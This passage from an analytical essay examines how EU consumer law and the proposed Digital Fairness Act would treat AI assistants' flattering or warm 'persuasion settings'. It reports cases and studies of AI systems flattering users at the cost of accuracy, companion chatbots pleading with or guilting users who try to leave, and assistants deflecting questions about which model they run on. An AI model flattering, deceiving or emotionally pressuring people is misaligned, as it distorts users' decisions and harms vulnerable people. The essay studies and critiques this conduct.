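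Article 5(3) also allows advertising exaggeration that nobody takes literally, so a provider may call its assistant the best listener in the world. This exception does little to excuse the assistant's flattery, because a user who asks for an opinion on her chapter and hears that it is ready for literary agents has good reason to take that literally.

### How the standard can change the verdict

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 50 are severely depressed, and the company adds an honestly labelled "always take my side" mode. Without the mode, 400 people would renew, including 20 of the depressed subscribers. With it, 415 renew, and all 15 extra renewals come from that group. The renewal rate rises from 40% to 70% among the depressed subscribers but only from 40% to 41.5% overall, a change an authority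 could easily attribute to chance.

The extra renewals wouldn't prove the practice unfair, since the mode may comfort these people. The authority would still have to show that the practice impaired their ability to make an informed decision. For example, they might have understood the label but no longer been able to discount praise when they heard it from nobody else. The authority would also have to show a lack of professional diligence, as under the general test, because Article 5(3) changes only whose reactions are considered.

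A flattering or warm setting may affect vulnerable groups differently. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, retraining a model to be warmer reduced its accuracy more when the user expressed sadness. The tests measured the assistant's answers, not what people decided after reading them, but the result suggests that an unhappy user may get a worse product from the same setting, and a company that tested its assistant would know this.

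An honest label therefore gives a company less protection under Article 5(3). It shows that the company told people what the mode does, but not whether the average member of the group could use the warning.

### Vulnerability that depends on the situation

*EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a 2021 report for BEUC by Natali Helberger, Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and colleagues, assesses the directive in a market where companies monitor behaviour, mine data and nudge customers. It proposes "digital vulnerability", which applies to everyone who uses these companies' services, not only to a few weak groups. People are vulnerable partly because of how a company designs its interface, their relationship with the company, and what it knows about them.

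AI assistants fit this description unusually well. The company designs the menu and can change the default, while the user comes to treat the assistant as a confidant and supplies the data by talking to it. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (roughly, "When your new friend belongs to a corporation", 2026) describes a Replika user who mentioned that a friend was coming to stay. Six weeks later, the chatbot asked whether the friend had got home safely. Some users of such apps said that this kind of memory and the apparent empathy led them to disclose more than they had meant to. Using the product can therefore make a person easier to influence, even if they were not an easy target when they signed up.

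Users' situations also change after they choose a setting. Someone might turn on "more warmth" in January, lose her job in February and start asking the assistant whether to borrow money. The setting stays on, and her account page may not show that anything has changed. A company could in principle check for vulnerability at the start if it were a fixed trait, but if it depends on circumstances, her choice in January is poor evidence of how the setting will affect her in March.

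Official bodies have accepted much of this criticism. *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concludes that most, if not all, consumers may be vulnerable online. *A Rights-Based Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that digital environments make all users vulnerable, though not equally.

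The claim about "all users" goes further than people's own reports. Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems* cites a BEUC survey from September 2023 in which a large minority of consumers (43%) did not feel fully in control of their decisions or of what they saw online. The survey doesn't disprove the claim, because people who are steered skilfully may feel entirely in control.

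A more serious difficulty is that Article 5(3) protects people who are particularly vulnerable, and a condition that everyone shares doesn't make anyone particularly vulnerable. The law blog Transformative Private Law criticizes policymakers for often using "vulnerability" as a loose umbrella term that offers little practical guidance. A judge who accepted that all users of an assistant were vulnerable would still have to decide which practices were unfair to them.

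The better conclusion from the universal argument is that lawmakers should change the general test, as Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) propose for the DSA Observatory. They would make exploiting digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence, so an authority could act without first identifying a weak group. Article 5(3) would still protect people whom a practice affects much more than others.

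### The proposed rewording

The DFA would replace the directive's list of causes. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new Article 5(3) refers to disability, age, credulity, or a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of the test through the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*.

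| Law | Causes of vulnerability | Condition for circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | Circumstances are not on the list |
| DFA (proposed) | Disability, age, credulity, a specific misfortune or circumstance | Grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement |
| UK Act of 2024 | Age, physical or mental health, credulity, "the circumstances they are in", among other things | No separate test of gravity, but the group must be particularly vulnerable in a foreseeable way |

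Sibony and colleagues welcome the new wording, which they read as recognising that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and doesn't depend on belonging to a category such as the old or the disabled. Someone who has just lost a spouse, for example, would no longer need to persuade a court that grief is an infirmity. They also think it helps that the proposal, in their view, consolidates interpretations developed over the years in an accessible and consistent text.

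In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that online vulnerability is situational, because financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how a person responds to a sales technique. Companies observe people's behaviour, infer their weaknesses and adapt. The old line between average and vulnerable consumers has therefore become hard to maintain. On this view, a test of gravity is too demanding, because a tired or lonely person can be easy to exploit without having suffered a grave misfortune.

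The two readings are compatible, because the proposal adds circumstances to the article and also attaches a condition to them. The strictness of that condition depends on what a circumstance has to impair. A lonely student may manage her rent and coursework well but be unable to cancel an AI companion that tells her it will miss her. She may count as vulnerable if her loneliness only has to impair her judgement about this product, but not if it has to impair her judgement in general.

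The phrase comes from the aggressive-practices rules in Article 9(c) of the UCPD, where it concerns a trader who knowingly exploits somebody's misfortune. A high threshold makes sense there, because exploiting a misfortune counts towards a finding that the trader acted aggressively. In Article 5(3), the phrase would only determine whose perspective the court adopts, and the authority would still have to prove that the practice was unfair. Requiring an equally grave misfortune for that purpose seems hard to justify.

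The new text might protect some people less than the Commission's current guidance, which covers vulnerabilities that depend on context. Because circumstances must be grave to count, a court could infer that lawmakers meant to exclude milder ones. Replacing "infirmity" with "disability" may have a similar effect, because a short illness can be an infirmity without being a disability and might then have to qualify as a grave circumstance. But courts would have to follow the new text, unlike the guidance, so even a narrower rule could help more people in practice.

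The British wording suits persuasion settings better. Business Companion's *Types of vulnerability*, a guide for British businesses, lists loneliness and social isolation among the possible causes of situational vulnerability and recommends assessing each case individually. The European Parliament and the member states could adopt similar wording in the DFA by removing the reference to gravity. The requirements that a group be particularly vulnerable and that the trader could have foreseen this vulnerability would still exclude trivial cases.

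### Whether choosing flattery is a sign of vulnerability

The available figures mostly cover the use of AI for companionship and advice, so they give a regulator little basis for treating the choice of a flattering mode as evidence that the user is lonely or insecure. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026), Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In Germany, the share who had used it for companionship was also about a third, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie.

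The young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but most of them had a strong friendship in person. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one such friendship, and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% was a companion user, at least 26 of every 33 companion users, or nearly four in five, had a strong friendship in person. People with good friends can still be lonely, but most of this group had someone else to talk to.

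The survey can't show why the companion users were lonelier. Lonely people may turn to AI, using AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. The long trials give no simple answer either. The cause matters less for Article 5(3) than for responsibility. A group can be vulnerable to a practice whatever made it so, but a company that sells comfort to lonely people is in a different position from one whose product helped to isolate them.

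It would be a mistake to apply the 33% to adults who turn on a flattering mode. Gallup's respondents were young, and some were minors, for whom the DFA has separate rules. Companionship also differs from flattery. A person may want a companion that argues, or want an assistant to praise their poems without ever calling it a friend.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to the question by testing unlabelled styles, and most participants picked the affirming AI. This counts against treating the choice as a sign of special vulnerability, because most of a group can't be unusually weak compared with its average member. But people who pick an affirming style without a label may differ from those who read that a mode exaggerates and turn it on anyway.

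Choosing the flattering mode could still be some evidence that a subscriber is depressed. Suppose that, of the same 1,000 subscribers, 60% of the 50 who are depressed turn the mode on, compared with 30% of the other 950. The mode then has 315 users, of whom 30 are depressed and 285 are not. Depressed subscribers make up 9.5% of these users, compared with 5% of all subscribers, which makes their presence easier for the company to foresee. But more than nine in ten of the mode's users would not be depressed, so the company could not sensibly treat the choice as a diagnosis.

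A provider could replace these invented rates with real ones by asking volunteers about their mood and loneliness before they see the menu, then comparing those who turn the mode on with those who don't. The order matters because surveying people after months of use would not separate who chose the mode from how it affected them.

### Adults who choose with open eyes

A novelist who turns on a flattering mode to get through a first draft may know exactly what she is doing. She plans to turn it off before revising and to show the manuscript to a highly critical friend. It would be insulting to tell her that the law regards people like her as credulous, and paternalistic to take the mode away for her own good.

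Article 5(3) doesn't require anyone to say this to her. It concerns what a company may do to a group, and a member of that group can still consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. It doesn't declare a person incompetent or cancel her choice, as a finding that a patient lacked capacity would. The situational account, on which anybody can be easy to exploit after a bereavement, is also less insulting and more accurate than the older one, which divides customers into the sound and the infirm.

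This doesn't fully answer the objection. If an authority finds a mode unfair to depressed users and the company withdraws it, the novelist loses it too. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think-tank report with input from technology companies, warns that careless rules on addictive design could remove what responsible users value, and that overly intrusive ones could push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services. The second risk is plausible for AI companions, since a person who loses an affectionate character has a strong reason to look for another.

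The risk is a reason to try mild remedies before bans. A company could keep the mode but leave it off until the user asks for it, restrict it to a single project, or have it expire after a month. These measures would take the novelist a few seconds. They would help a depressed user more, though perhaps not enough. If an authority still found serious harm, it would have a better case for stricter measures. Trying mild remedies first also fits the Court of Justice's approach in *Compass Banca*.

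Some of the argument from autonomy also supports regulation. A company that learns when a user is most miserable and offers her a more expensive companion at that moment shows little respect for her ability to run her own life. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) warn in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* that personalised marketing can create new vulnerabilities as well as benefits. The novelist didn't ask to be targeted this way when she chose a flattering mode, and she can object to it as strongly as anyone.

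### Protecting people without profiling them

The technology industry's main objection is that a company can't protect vulnerable users unless it knows who they are. In *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), CIPL, a privacy think tank, points out that vulnerability changes with people's health, finances and social lives. To avoid breaking a fairness law based on something so changeable, companies might profile users more invasively, continually collecting or inferring data about all of these and about psychological traits. They might also avoid technologies that hide personal details, because these would make it harder to check who was vulnerable.

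*Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, reports similar worries from a meeting CCIA held in Brussels. Many participants thought a dynamic definition of vulnerability would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the principle in EU privacy law that companies should collect no more personal data than they need.

The objection is strong against a rule that requires different treatment for each user, because an assistant that regularly tried to work out whether someone was too sad to be complimented would be intrusive and often wrong. But Article 5(3) concerns foreseeable effects on a group. A company can test a label with bereaved volunteers, improve it and show it to everybody, just as a shop can build a ramp without finding out which customers use wheelchairs.

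Lawmakers can also rule out a duty to profile. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the DFA's articles on personalised advertising and pricing provide that traders need not process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. The restrictions on personalised pricing apply only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer belongs to one of these groups. These articles don't govern flattering modes, but a similar sentence in Article 5(3) would address much of CIPL's concern.

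Companies have also profiled people's weaknesses without any law requiring it. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives "fragile senior" as an example of the labels they attach to consumers. CIPL quotes European Commission figures in which 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. CIPL rightly stresses that this was only an impression. But it would be odd if a company could use a profile to sell to lonely people and then cite their privacy as a reason not to consider how its product affects them.

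The proposed advertising rules would address only part of this problem, by banning advertisements targeted through profiling that uses specially protected data, such as health data. The Commission's preferred option had also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but the blog notes that the proposed article on advertising lacks it. In a partner-products setting, the ban could therefore cover a sales pitch based on the user's diagnosis but not one based on a quarrel with her husband.

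CIPL recommends defining and prohibiting unfair practices instead of classifying people, and its examples include exploitative engagement loops. Helberger and her co-authors want far broader rules, but they too would focus on what companies do. For a persuasion setting, that could mean banning guilt-inducing replies to any user who tries to leave or turn off a mode. The ban would protect lonely users without requiring the company to identify them as lonely.

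Some protection has to respond to the individual. If a user tells the assistant that he can't see a reason to go on, it should stop agreeing with him, whatever setting he chose. The assistant already has to interpret his message to answer it, so the company doesn't need to store a label such as "depressed" on his account, let alone pass one to the people who sell subscriptions.

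## The EU proposal to require off switches

Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require traders to let adults disable features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Because the rule would cover every adult, companies would not have to guess who is lonely or grieving. Companies have so far offered persuasion settings voluntarily, and they can cite a user's choice in their own defence. The proposal would require companies to offer some of these controls.

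The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would set stricter rules for children. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the articles that create legal duties.

### What users could turn off

The features include endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, misleading push notifications and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* ("How the EU wants to protect consumers online"), reports that the Commission could add others later. Article 17 reportedly also covers AI that simulates a relationship to prolong the interaction. Domínguez de Olazábal describes this part more loosely as "certain AI interactions".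 The exact wording will matter because the narrower description fits a companion character that says it will miss the user, but perhaps not a general assistant that praises everyone's business plans.

Article 17 would cover a flattering mode only if it encouraged compulsive or excessive use, so misleading people would not be enough. Someone who returns to an assistant a little more often because it agreed with them isn't necessarily using it excessively. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to want the AI more while liking it less are a better example of what the article seems to be about.

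Article 17 would also add little for users who turned a mode on themselves, because they can already turn it off. It could help more when a company makes its AI warm by default, because users didn't ask for that warmth and may be unable to remove it.

"Off" is harder to define for an AI's manner than for a feature like autoplay. An assistant's warmth comes partly from its training, and ChatGPT's warmth control only goes down to "Less." If Article 17 covered this kind of warmth, OpenAI would have to build an alternative for users to switch to, such as a version it had tested for even-handedness.

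Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that AI companions answer at any hour and never end a conversation themselves. It compares this to endless scrolling, which also lacks a natural stopping point. A company could hardly switch off constant availability, but it could let users set a time limit. Other features would be easier to disable. Some Replika characters have told users that they no longer feel like an AI, or have simulated a pregnancy, and a company could offer a setting that prevents this.

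An off switch also differs from consent. A company that complied with Article 17 would let its users opt out, but it would not have permission from those who never used the switch.

### Manipulative interfaces and attempts to evade the rules

Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces this wording to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks. That act's rule applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or EU privacy law covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a company whose assistant talks to each user privately and may not count as a platform.

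Article 10 would be easier for an authority to use than the general test. Under Article 5(4)(c) of the proposal, any breach of the chapter on digital fairness, which includes Article 10, is automatically unfair, so the authority would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

An authority would still have to prove more or less depending on how "otherwise" is read. It could argue that it need only show that an interface is likely to deceive or manipulate people. A company could answer that "otherwise" makes deception and manipulation two ways of distorting economic behaviour, so the authority must always link the interface to a decision about the product. If the company is right, Article 10 would not cover flattery whose only effect is to prolong a user's quarrel with her sister.

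A settings screen is part of an interface. The assistant's replies may be too, if the DFA follows the Digital Services Act, which defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. According to Ströbele Romero, the proposal defines dark patterns as interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate consumers, but courts would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. An honest label would be a strong defence for a flattering mode if manipulation has to be covert, but a weaker one under an account like Sunstein's.

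Article 10(2) would make ten designs unlawful in all circumstances by adding them to the blacklist in Annex I. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Reports on drafts from just before publication also mention free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions (Euronews, *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows*, 2026) and pre-ticked options (Loupia, *Bruxelles veut interdire les fausses alertes de stock et neuf autres pièges*, roughly "Brussels wants to ban false stock alerts and nine other traps", 2026).

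The entry on repeated attempts is the most relevant to AI companions. A character that asks three times whether the user really wants to turn off its affectionate mode would probably fall under it. A single plea might not. Most of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied came after a user tried to end one conversation, and a company could argue that the entry does not cover that kind of decision. An authority could still challenge such messages under Article 10(1).

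Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. Suppose a company provides an off switch for its companion's declarations of love, but turns them back on with each update or moves them to a new feature called "Closeness" with its own switch. The company has technically provided a switch, but Article 29 would let an authority consider whether the user can actually get rid of the declarations.

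### Why the Commission did not choose "off by default"

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission wrote in its impact assessment, which compares policy options, that it rejected this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, accepted that addictive design can harm adults too, Ströbele Romero reports. But she said many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning, so she wants people to be able to choose. She said the control must be "very visible".

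This is a good argument against banning streaks, but it doesn't justify having them on by default. Adults who like them could turn them on, and a rule requiring companies to ask first would respect their choice just as well. The case for having features on by default has to rest on people who would enjoy a feature but never get round to turning it on. There probably are such people, as there were in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment on organ donation. But the same inertia would keep other people using features they would rather not have, and the company gains from that.

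The Commission's public consultation also gives opponents of its choice some support. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt into such features. If nobody else favoured opt-in, these people were a majority of all respondents only if more than 86% of respondents supported EU action. People also choose whether to answer a consultation, so respondents may care more about the subject than most Europeans do, and their answers can't establish what the public would prefer.

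The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This estimate covers the whole package, from subscriptions to video games, so it doesn't show which default is better either. To compare the two defaults, the Commission would need to know how much time people would save under each.

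### The comparison with cookie banners

Several critics think the Commission has given users work that companies should do. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, told Ströbele Romero's outlet that addictive features should be off by default and that making users disable them isn't enough. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens, predicted that the rule would become another "stupid cookie banner" and that people would have to accept or reject addictive features whenever they open a website or app. She also said that technology companies had asked for this opt-out approach, and warned of a "historic mistake".

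Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a political effect. Companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate, and people's frustration with it became an argument against privacy law. She expects confusing controls and repeated choices to provoke the same reaction here, until somebody proposes weakening the rules in the name of simplification.

The comparison with cookie banners is less favourable to opt-in than these critics suggest. The banners exist because EU law has an opt-in rule, which requires websites to get consent before they use most tracking cookies. Companies that lose money when people refuse have a reason to keep asking and to make refusing tedious. If features such as streaks were off by default, companies would have the same reason to show pop-ups asking people to turn them on. A company that only has to provide an off switch can leave it on a settings page without interrupting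 anyone, although Virkkunen's promise of a "very visible" control might rule that out.

Cookie banners are therefore better evidence about who controls the request for consent than about whether a feature should be on or off by default. Under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule, the law would have to limit how often companies may ask and how they may phrase the request. Articles 10 and 29 could set some of these limits. With the limits in place, an opt-in rule would at least ensure that the people using a feature had asked for it.

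### Whether "addictive" is the right word

In a statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, Patrick Grady calls the whole category "made-up" and "incredibly misleading". He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that it confuses addiction with attention and engagement. He says books and television might also count as addictive if the test is whether something leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

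Grady is right that "addictive" suggests a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support, and there is even less evidence about AI companions than about social media. None of the trials that followed people for weeks showed that a persuasion setting causes addiction.

Consumer law covers harms other than illness, such as the harm a shop does to its customers by falsely announcing a closing-down sale. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue for regulation because manipulative and addictive designs can systematically undermine people's autonomy and well-being, and companies that profit from engagement have an incentive to use them. A person who stays up until 2 a.m. because of an AI companion's repeated pleas to keep chatting has grounds for complaint even if no doctor would call her addicted.

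Grady's point about books is harder to answer, because people also stay up until two reading novels. The proposal needs a way to distinguish a feature that is hard to put down because it is good from one that overrides what people want. One possible test is whether people use the feature longer than they say they want to and would welcome help to stop. Many readers would sometimes fail that test, but an AI companion, unlike a novelist, can adjust what it says when a particular user says goodbye.

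The weakness of the evidence also matters more for some remedies than for others. Users who are happy with a feature lose nothing if it has an off switch, so lawmakers can reasonably require one on modest evidence. They would need better evidence to turn the feature off by default for everyone, and better evidence still to ban it.

### Whether a feature with an off switch could still be unlawful

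Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices might already prohibit some of the features in Article 17, even where users can opt out. She thinks lawmakers should clarify this, so that an off switch never becomes "a convenient defense for manipulation".

The structure of the proposal supports her. Breaking one of the new digital rules makes a practice unfair, but a practice that obeys them could still be unfair under the rules carried over from the UCPD. The European Commission describes the present directive as a "general safety net".

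A company's best reply is that Article 10 should not be read to ban what lawmakers chose not to ban in Article 17. If leaving an addictive feature on by default were manipulation under Article 10, Article 17 would be nearly pointless, since nobody needs an off switch for a feature that the law forbids. This argument is sound, but it only defends leaving the feature on by default. The rules don't conflict, because a company can provide the switch and also refrain from deceiving or pressuring people.

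An authority would therefore probably need to find something wrong beyond the feature being on. The invented cases below concern an AI companion that tells users it misses them.

| What the company does | Article 17 | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the feature plainly and puts the switch on the first settings screen | Complies | Probably lawful, unless evidence shows that the messages impair the average consumer's decisions |
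| Hides the switch five screens deep | Probably a breach | Probably a breach of Article 29, and perhaps a blacklisted design |
| Provides an easy switch, but has the character plead with anyone who uses it | Complies on paper | Article 29, Article 10 and, if the pleading is repeated, probably the blacklist |
| Provides an easy switch, but advertises the companion's advice as impartial when it flatters | Complies | Misleading, if the claim is likely to affect a decision to subscribe or stay |

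The switch would still help the company in some disputes, because an easy exit removes one of the barriers that count towards finding a practice aggressive. It would help much less against a charge of deception, because people don't turn off a feature when they believe a false description of it. It would also help much less where flattery makes users think well of the assistant's judgement, because they would see no reason to look for the switch.

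### Why a setting would not be enough for children

The KIDS Act proposal would instead require providers to avoid design that is likely to create emotional dependency in minors, so a company could not comply by letting a 14-year-old turn the design off. Ströbele Romero reports that the proposal would also ban for children the kinds of features that the DFA would let adults disable.

*Digital Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists a child-protection measure that lies between the two: disabling streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default. The same list includes safeguards around AI chatbots on online platforms.

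| | Adults, under the DFA | Minors, under the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The user, by turning the feature off | The provider, by avoiding the design |
| If the user does nothing | The feature may stay on | The design should not be there |
| Effect of choosing the feature | It stays available | The choice doesn't release the provider from its duty |

Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie describes a case that shows why lawmakers might not rely on a child's choices. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, created a character on Character.AI and wrote to it almost daily, telling it things that neither his parents nor his therapist knew. He died by suicide shortly after a last exchange with it, and his mother sued Character.AI and Google. The case can't establish how far the chatbot contributed to his death. But he had created the character and kept going back to it, so an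 off switch that he had to use himself would have offered him little protection.

The usual reason for treating children differently is that they are less able to judge what they are agreeing to and how it may affect them, though not every adult judges well. Domínguez de Olazábal, whom Ströbele Romero quotes, argues that practices that harm everyone should be unlawful for everyone, with extra protection for children where they need it. She also objects that rules only for minors lead to more age checks, which her organisation opposes. This problem is acute for an assistant that people of all ages use, because the company must either find out who is under 18 or give everyone the version made safe for children.

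### Where the proposals stand

Neither proposal is law. The Commission published the DFA on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on it. They can amend Article 17, and Barley's and van Sparrentak's remarks suggest that some members will try to require opt-in. Parliament has called for legislation on addictive design since December 2023, but that doesn't show a majority would support opt-in.

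If the DFA passes as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this short for a law that would make companies redesign so many interfaces. Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover depend on a separate reform of enforcement. Lawmakers could therefore adopt the off switch without these fines.

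The Commission could later extend the lists in Articles 10 and 17 through delegated acts, rules it makes under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. It could then add a new technique, such as a companion's guilt-inducing farewell, without waiting for another full law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The blog predicts a dispute over how much the Commission may prohibit this way, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council.

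## Judging four settings step by step

The Digital Fairness Act is still only a proposal, so anyone judging a persuasion setting now must use existing law and evidence. Six steps cover most of what matters, and their order saves work. If nobody can say which norm a user has waived, there is no point checking whether the user understood the waiver. All the figures in the last column are invented and describe a flattering mode that has problems.

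| Step | Question | Design choice that helps | Invented result that should worry the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm and gain | What does the user allow that would otherwise wrong them, and who profits? | A minimum of accuracy that no setting can lower | 14% of factual answers are wrong with the mode on, 8% with it off |
| Understanding | Does the user know about effects that could change their mind? | A label stating measured effects; sample answers side by side | 62% pass a question with four possible answers |
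| Menu | Would the user have chosen this from a different menu? | An active choice, or flattery off by default | 66% use the mode when it is on by default, 28% when it is off |
| Exit and renewal | Can the user leave, and do they still want the mode after time away? | An easy exit; expiry after a set period | 55% want it back after a week without it; 88% want to keep it if asked while using it |
| Vulnerability | Does the mode affect some group much worse? | Limits that apply to everyone | 45% of recently bereaved volunteers pass the question |
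| Law | Could the provider defend the label and the screen to an authority? | Dated records of labels, screens and tests | The provider has no test that supports its label |

An outsider with an ordinary account can test an assistant's accuracy and read its labels. But measuring the effect of a default or a week's break requires control of the product, so a regulator or consumer group would need the provider's help.

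### The norm, the gain and a minimum of accuracy

We can find the norm by completing the sentence "By choosing this, I allow the assistant to..." with something that would otherwise be objectionable. For the running coach, the ending is "pester me". It is hard to think of an ending for "more warmth", so either warmth needs no permission or the setting does something its name doesn't mention.

The provider can find out which by asking the assistant the same questions at each setting. Suppose a version tested for even-handedness gets 8% of 1,625 factual questions wrong, "more warmth" gets 9% wrong, and a flattering mode gets 14% wrong. With that many questions, chance could easily produce a gap of about two percentage points, so the extra point for warmth may not be real, but the extra six for flattery probably are. If the provider has promised that no setting will add more than three points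 to the error rate, it has to fix the flattering mode before offering it. Each setting must be compared with the tested version because the default may be agreeable too.

A minimum like this protects people who never read the label, and it takes away little that they wanted, since hardly anyone who asks for encouragement wants a wrong drug dosage. However, adults sometimes do want falsehoods. OpenAI (2025) describes a user who asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and reasons that supplying them isn't lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The minimum should therefore cover only sincere questions, though the assistant will sometimes misjudge which ones are sincere.

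Many sincere questions also have no answer key, such as whether a business plan is good. In its own tests, OpenAI pairs each prompt with a short rubric stating what a compliant answer must contain, and a second model uses the rubric to grade the answer. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt. An auditor could use this method by writing a business plan with no customers and a rubric that requires the answer to mention this, then counting how often answers under each setting leave it out. Somebody has to decide which flaws are serious enough to mention, so this is less objective than checking facts, but it would catch much of the harm that a test of facts would miss.

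### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

Both companies publish rules that bear on which norms users can waive. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a public account of how it wants its models to behave. The company revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI revises its Model Spec") explains that every principle has one of five levels:

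- **Root:** no instruction in a conversation can override the principle.
- **System:** OpenAI can adjust it, for instance to suit the user's age, but developers and users can't.
- **Developer:** companies that build products on the model can change it.
- **User:** users can lift it by a clear instruction.
- **Guideline:** it gives way whenever the context makes that obvious.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec put its rules against sycophancy and lying at the user level, so a user could lift either rule explicitly but not by implication. The assistant was supposed to be a firm sounding board, and by default it could not tell even white lies to make someone feel better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new texts and finds the hierarchy of levels fundamentally unchanged. If the two rules are also still at the user level, an adult may ask ChatGPT for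 flattery, provided they ask clearly.

The revised text supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer this wish from what it thinks they want to hear. A user who only moves a warmth slider has not clearly asked for false praise. OpenAI's rule therefore comes close to Manson and O'Neill's view that consent waives a particular norm, and critics can hold the company to that rule. If ChatGPT's warmth control made answers less accurate, OpenAI couldn't say that users had waived the rule against lying.

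But under the October 2025 version, OpenAI or a developer could also lift it with explicit instructions. In one example, a company tells its chatbot to deflect questions about which model it runs on. OpenAI counts the evasive answer as compliant, but notes that misleading people may break its usage policies. Someone using an app built on OpenAI's model could therefore be misled because the app's maker permitted it.

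Users can't waive every rule, either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. In October 2025, one such limit barred the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. If a user wrote that friends never understood him and he might stop talking to them, the assistant was supposed to acknowledge his frustration but not encourage him to cut them off, even if he had selected "Always take my side."

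Another limit concerned political persuasion. OpenAI's example is a 41-year-old father of two daughters who plans to vote for a candidate and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant could give him general arguments for the opponent but couldn't tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get round the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Even if the father's judgement is excellent, the company can't check that the person giving permission is the person the message will influence.

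Users can get insults more easily. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models behave, and gives the example of a user overriding a default against abuse by asking to be "roasted". OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec yet, so these rules are evidence of what the company intends rather than of what any setting does.

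Anthropic's position is harder to determine because it relies less on rules. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's view that Claude's position and influence make honesty "even more crucial" than it is for humans, and lists non-deception and non-manipulation among the qualities Anthropic wants in Claude. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell says that telling someone a hard truth can be a way of caring for them, as long as it isn't harsh. None of this is a list of permissions, so someone who wants to know how far Claude would go along with "always take my side" has to try it.

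Anthropic concedes that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable. It thinks clear rules work best where errors would do serious harm, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three are reasons for a fixed minimum of accuracy, at least on medicine and money. Without one, a provider that earns more when it flatters people will be tempted to let accuracy slip.

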